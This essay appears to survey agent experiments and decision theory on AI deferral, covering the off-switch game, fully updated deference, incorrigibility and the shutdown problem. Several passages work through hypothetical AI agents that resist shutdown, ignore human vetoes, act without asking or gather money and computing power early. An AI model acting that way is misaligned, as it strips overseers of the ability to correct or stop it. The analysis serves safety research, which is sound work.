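A direct test would vary how changeable an environment is and measure whether language-model agents delay irreversible actions or give up more to stay flexible. No such experiment turned up in searches of recent preprints, though one may exist elsewhere. Related experiments address parts of the question, starting with whether agents notice that their environment has changed.

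Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, gave eight language models a series of decisions in settings such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined which of four actions was best, and the models could test cases to work it out. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One factor was replaced and another reversed its effect. On a scale where random choice scores zero and perfect choice scores 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. Scores were 6.2% higher on average when the rule stayed the same. Gemini identified 64% of what had changed, and the weakest model identified 6%.

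The experiment measures exploration, and none of its actions closes off later ones. But it suggests that observation lag is a practical problem, because a model cannot use its freedom to respond to a change it has not detected. More testing did not reliably solve this problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran the most tests, including the most repeat tests after the change, but scored below both Gemini and GPT-6 Sol.

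A simpler test gave a similar result for Centaur, a model built to imitate human choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), one of two options gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the odds swapped. Centaur shifted away from the formerly better option only weakly, and in some runs not at all, so an agent like it would gain little from being able to switch.

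The closest evidence on irreversible actions comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They asked agents to do things such as cancel a flight reservation for a named customer, and varied what the agents' search tool revealed about a second reservation in the same name. Across 36 earlier models, agents acted in 80% of runs when only one record matched, and in 20% when the search listed two matching records. When the search showed one record but gave the total as two, they acted in 54% of runs, although another search would have shown them the second. In that last case, the newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second record and never went ahead.

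Those newest models therefore behave much as the theory recommends when information is very easy to get and the action can't be undone. They did so only when they had some sign that there was more to learn. When the search returned one of the two records with no sign of the other, they acted in at least 93% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better, in the sense that an agent whose tools return the same results in two situations must act equally often in both before it asks a question. An agent that can't detect a change in its environment is in the same position.

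Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier models a way to undo the action. Models that had held back became more likely to act, as real-options theory predicts when an action becomes reversible. But this did not test volatility, because the second reservation was a fixed fact that the agent could look up, and the records were not changing. The caution was also easy to alter. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorized cut the rate of acting from 54% to 9%, so the behaviour may depend more on instructions than on any estimate of the value of waiting.

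Other experiments show that missing information alone does not reliably make agents pause. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of an agent's task with meaningless letters and allowed the agent to ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol kept acting in 81% of responses in a simulated household, 37% in a science laboratory and 95% in an online shop, both also simulated. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) measures how long language-model agents wait for a reward, but it varies their social setting, personas and tool budgets rather than uncertainty.

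Some developers build deferral into the agent instead of relying on it to emerge. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action and hands the decision to a larger model when its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is the same whether or not the action can be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the timing of deferral as a stopping problem. If the agent waits, it may learn whether it needs help, but it may also do something irreversible in the meantime, so handing over is most useful before it commits. The paper also notes that handing over wherever the agent is least certain is not the best rule, because the benefit depends on whether the other decision-maker would do better.

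The two-branch example could serve as the missing experiment. An experimenter could tell a language-model agent the switching rate, show it the state either immediately or one step late, and find the highest fee it would pay to avoid committing. An agent that responded only to how unsettled its environment seemed would pay more each time the rate rose. An agent that understood the value of flexibility would also pay more as the rate rose if it saw the state immediately, but if it saw the state one step late, it would pay up to 29% at a rate of 0.2 and nothing at 0.5.

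## Waiting, acquiring options and accepting shutdown

An agent can keep its options open by avoiding an irreversible act, by acquiring new options, or by leaving a decision to someone who knows more. The same rise in uncertainty can lead an agent to hold back, to spend sooner on new options, or to give up control.

### Holding back and buying in

Suppose an asset will be worth either 100 + s or 100 − s next year, with equal odds, and ignore discounting. An agent can buy it for 90, either now or next year. Buying now has an expected gain of 10, whatever the value of s. If s is above 10, an agent that waits will buy only after good news, for an expected gain of ½ × (10 + s), which is more than 10. A larger s therefore makes waiting more valuable, as in the widget factory example.

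Now suppose the agent cannot buy the asset yet. A seller offers it the right to buy the asset next year for 100, asks 20 for that right, and will not repeat the offer. The agent would use the right only if the asset rose, so the right is worth s/2.

| Spread s | Value of waiting to buy at 90 | Gain from paying 20 for the right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | −5 |
| 60 | 25 | 10 |

The agent should refuse the offer at a spread of 30 and accept it at 60, so greater volatility makes it spend money sooner. Economists call this kind of right a growth option, because investing now gives the agent the chance to invest more later. The first stage of the tunnel, which cost 10 and gave the builder the choice of finishing it, was also a growth option.

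The two columns differ because the value of waiting depends on how far the asset might fall, as the bad news principle states, while the value of the right depends on how far it might rise. The owner of the right loses 20 whether the asset falls to 40 or to nothing.

However, volatility does not always justify buying options. If the seller would still accept 20 after the news, the agent should wait and buy the right only if the asset has gone up. At s = 60, waiting would be worth 20, compared with 10 for buying before the news. If the seller knows the spread and charges s/2, the agent gains nothing from buying the right at any level of volatility.

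### Early investment that strengthens a later position

A firm can create a growth option by investing early. In *Strategic Growth Options* (1998), Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti model a firm that can invest before it knows how large a market will be. Early investment improves its later competitive position, so rivals stay out or leave it a larger share. Greater uncertainty encourages early investment when this advantage is strong and favours waiting when it is weak.

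A simplified example shows why. A plant costs 10, and the market's size will be 12 + s or 12 − s with equal probability. The price equals the market's size minus the quantity on sale, and production costs nothing. A monopolist earns a quarter of the square of the market's size, while each of two competing firms earns a ninth of that square. A firm that waits will face a rival, and it will build only if its profit would cover the plant's cost.

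| Spread s | Wait | Build early and keep the rival out | Build early but face the rival anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| 6 | 13 | 35 | 10 |
| 12 | 27 | 62 | 22 |

If building early keeps the rival out, its advantage over waiting grows from 20 to 35 as the spread increases. A firm sells more at a higher price in a larger market, so having no rival is especially valuable when demand might be very high. If the rival enters anyway, building early is worth 3 less than waiting at the smaller spread and 5 less at the larger one, because only a firm that waited can stay out of a small market.

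This resembles an AI agent acquiring resources more closely than the value of waiting does. An agent that does not know what it will need may have reason to collect money, computing power and access to other systems early, especially if they will be harder to get later or rivals might take them. The agent in the power-seeking theorem, by contrast, already knows what it needs.

Uncertainty therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent passive. The agent might postpone every irreversible use of its resources while spending heavily to get more of them, much as oil companies in the mid-1980s bought drilling rights but put off drilling.

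### Letting a human decide

An agent can also leave a decision to someone with better information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants what is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act immediately and prevent the human from intervening, or switch itself off for a payoff of zero. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

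A rational human allows the action only if U is not negative, so proposing it is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). It therefore gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by deferring. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, the results are:

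| Standard deviation of U | Chance of a veto, mean 1 | Gain from deferring, mean 1 | Gain from deferring, mean 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.15 | 0.52 |

A robot gains more from deferring to a human veto when it is less sure of the action's value, U, and gains less when it expects the action to be very good. When the mean of U is positive, the gain equals the expected harm that the veto would prevent. The bad news principle applies here too, since a larger possible benefit gives the robot no extra reason to defer.

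This works only if the human's decision depends on U. If something random, such as lightning, might switch the robot off, waiting would give the robot a weighted average of E[U] and zero, which can't be better than the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that can't learn about its reward can replace its range of possible rewards with their average and behave exactly as before.

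The robot is uncertain about how valuable its action is to the human, which is different from volatility in its surroundings. A changing environment gives the robot more reason to defer only if the human understands the consequences of the change better than the robot does. Asking must also lose little value. If the robot's estimate of the action's value has a mean and standard deviation of 1, it should not ask when doing so would lose more than 0.08 in value.

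### When the agent has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn U, and then decide for itself. If U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, deferring to a perfectly rational human is worth 1.40. Learning U independently is worth the same amount if doing so loses no utility, and it becomes the better choice if there is any chance of human error.

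In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that learns from repeated orders. They prove that if the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers the human's preferences can do better than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only orders that were best for the human. If its model of the human were correct, its disobedience would benefit the human.

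Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a harder problem, called fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a deliberately absurd example, in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but does not know the colour. While it is unsure, it has a reason to consult people. Once it knows the colour, it no longer needs their judgement and will not let them stop it. Yudkowsky adds that the AI could foresee this and protect itself from shutdown in advance.

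Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replies that such an AI must have started by giving zero probability to everything people really want. He says an AI with broader initial beliefs would keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. Russell also questions whether the AI could safely refuse shutdown while it gathers information, since continuing to run might itself do harm by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't have to become certain before it stops asking. It will stop once it would lose more than it gains by gathering further evidence, and he expects any learning rule people can now write down to leave it far from human values at that point.

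They disagree largely about whether an AI's model of human preferences could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. If it could, learning does not make the AI safe to leave running. Otherwise, the loss of deference matters less, although the AI still would not accept shutdown once it had learned enough. Russell's reply is therefore a better defence of the AI's eventual behaviour than of people's ability to stop it.

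A changing environment can partly restore the incentive to defer. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the human in one state and −1 in another, with a switching rate of q. The human always knows the state, but the robot learns it only by asking. If the human approved the action t steps ago, asking again is worth

½ − ½(1 − 2q)^t,

which is the probability that the action has since become harmful. If q is zero, one answer removes the incentive for good. At q = 0.05, asking again is worth 0.05 after one step, 0.20 after five and 0.33 after ten. But if the robot can see the state change for itself, it gains nothing by asking.

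### Human error and misleading answers

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that a robot should sometimes ignore a human who is likely to make mistakes. For a bell-curve belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

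π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of human judgement, which matters more when the robot is less certain. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. When U has a positive mean, the robot should act without asking if the expected benefit lost to mistaken vetoes exceeds the expected harm prevented by correct ones. If the human is equally likely to err in either direction and U has a mean of 1, deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 7% when U's standard deviation is 1, 22% when it is 2, and 35% when it is 4. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*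 (2025) also finds that a robot dealing with a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

A confident robot may tolerate very little error. In an example from Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If the user's answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth

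0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

The assistant should therefore stop deferring when the error rate ε exceeds about 1.2%. If the value instead ranges from −40 to 60, an equally wide spread, the assistant should defer unless ε exceeds 31%. The decision depends on how likely the booking is to be a mistake and how bad that mistake would be.

Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring from learning. An assistant that defers must do what the user's answer indicates, while one that only learns can still choose for itself after hearing the answer. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7 and learning is worth 40, because an assistant free to choose would book the hotel whatever the user answered. I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse, but his theorem does not imply that the agent should let its informant decide.

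The theorem also has conditions, and an uncertain agent might not listen when they aren't met. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the theorem can fail in strategic settings, where an agent's actions affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. Neth adds that some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that cannot assign precise probabilities, would rather avoid free information. The same may be true of an agent that doubts whether it will update its beliefs correctly.

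These objections are most serious when the action is irreversible, unlike a mistaken hotel booking, which can probably be cancelled. Neth considers an AI that could stop climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. If the AI is confident that people would approve and suspects that their answers may mislead it, it might go ahead without asking. In the off-switch game, this permanent harm affects the AI's choice only if the AI includes it in its estimate of U, so an AI that is confidently wrong about U loses its caution as well as its deference.

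Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. They find that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about obeys too little, while one that considers irrelevant features obeys more. They also suggest using the human's first order as a test. A robot with a suitable learning method should almost always follow that order, so one inclined to refuse is probably missing something from its model and should defer. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the designers' choice of model and learning method as well as on the robot's uncertainty.

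### Information on both sides

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

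| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and seeks approval only for the newer code. The best plan can therefore sometimes deny the user a veto, even when the assistant and the user want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

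Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the assistant should always ask when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the whole number, the assistant should run one kind of code without asking and ask only about the other kind, because the user can now veto that kind more precisely.

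Full communication solves this problem. If the assistant first tells the user which kind of code it has, the user can approve exactly the right cases, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant can always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the AI can communicate everything it has observed. But they also show that a little extra communication can make the AI defer less if it still can't communicate everything. Full disclosure may be practical when there are only two kinds of code, but it would be much harder for an AI that monitors thousands of machines.

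### A switch that does not depend on the agent's beliefs

People most need an off switch when the AI's model of what they want is wrong, which is also when its uncertainty is least likely to make it defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot tries to maximize a human's reward that it has to infer. Carey's robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward formula. Half of the time, the error makes an action worth −50 seem worth 54. The robot is uncertain about a number in the formula but not about the formula itself, so it ignores an order to shut down. The expected loss from these cases is 2.5, while the human can gain at most 2 from the robot.

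If the designers program the robot to obey every shutdown order regardless of its beliefs, the human can get an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which it would receive the order. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down does not help, because it will then shut itself down even when it is working properly. Carey favours a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small, verified part of the system rather than on a correct model of everything people value.

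A shutdown mechanism is hard to design for an agent that pursues goals. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the agent's current task. The agent remains uncertain about human preferences, but shutdown does not depend on that uncertainty alone.

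### Whose options shutdown removes

Consider an agent with a goal of its own and an opportunity whose value to that goal has a mean of 1. The agent will see the value before deciding whether to take the opportunity. Shutdown would deprive it of E[max(U, 0)], where U is now the value to the agent. Compare this with a robot that serves a human who knows U:

| Standard deviation of U | What the first agent loses by being shut down | What the robot gains by accepting a human veto |
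|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.15 |

Both columns rise by the same amounts because greater uncertainty makes the ability to choose after learning U more valuable. The agent with its own goal expects to make that choice itself, so it has more reason to resist shutdown. The robot expects the human to make it, so it has more reason to leave the switch working.

An AI that serves human interests is not necessarily in the second position. If it expects to learn what people need sooner or more accurately than they do, it may see shutdown as losing a chance to help them, and greater uncertainty will then make it more reluctant to stop. The people in charge also hold an option, the ability to switch the AI off, which becomes more valuable as the AI's behaviour becomes harder to predict. The AI will value that option as they do only if it shares their goals and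 trusts their judgement about when to use it.
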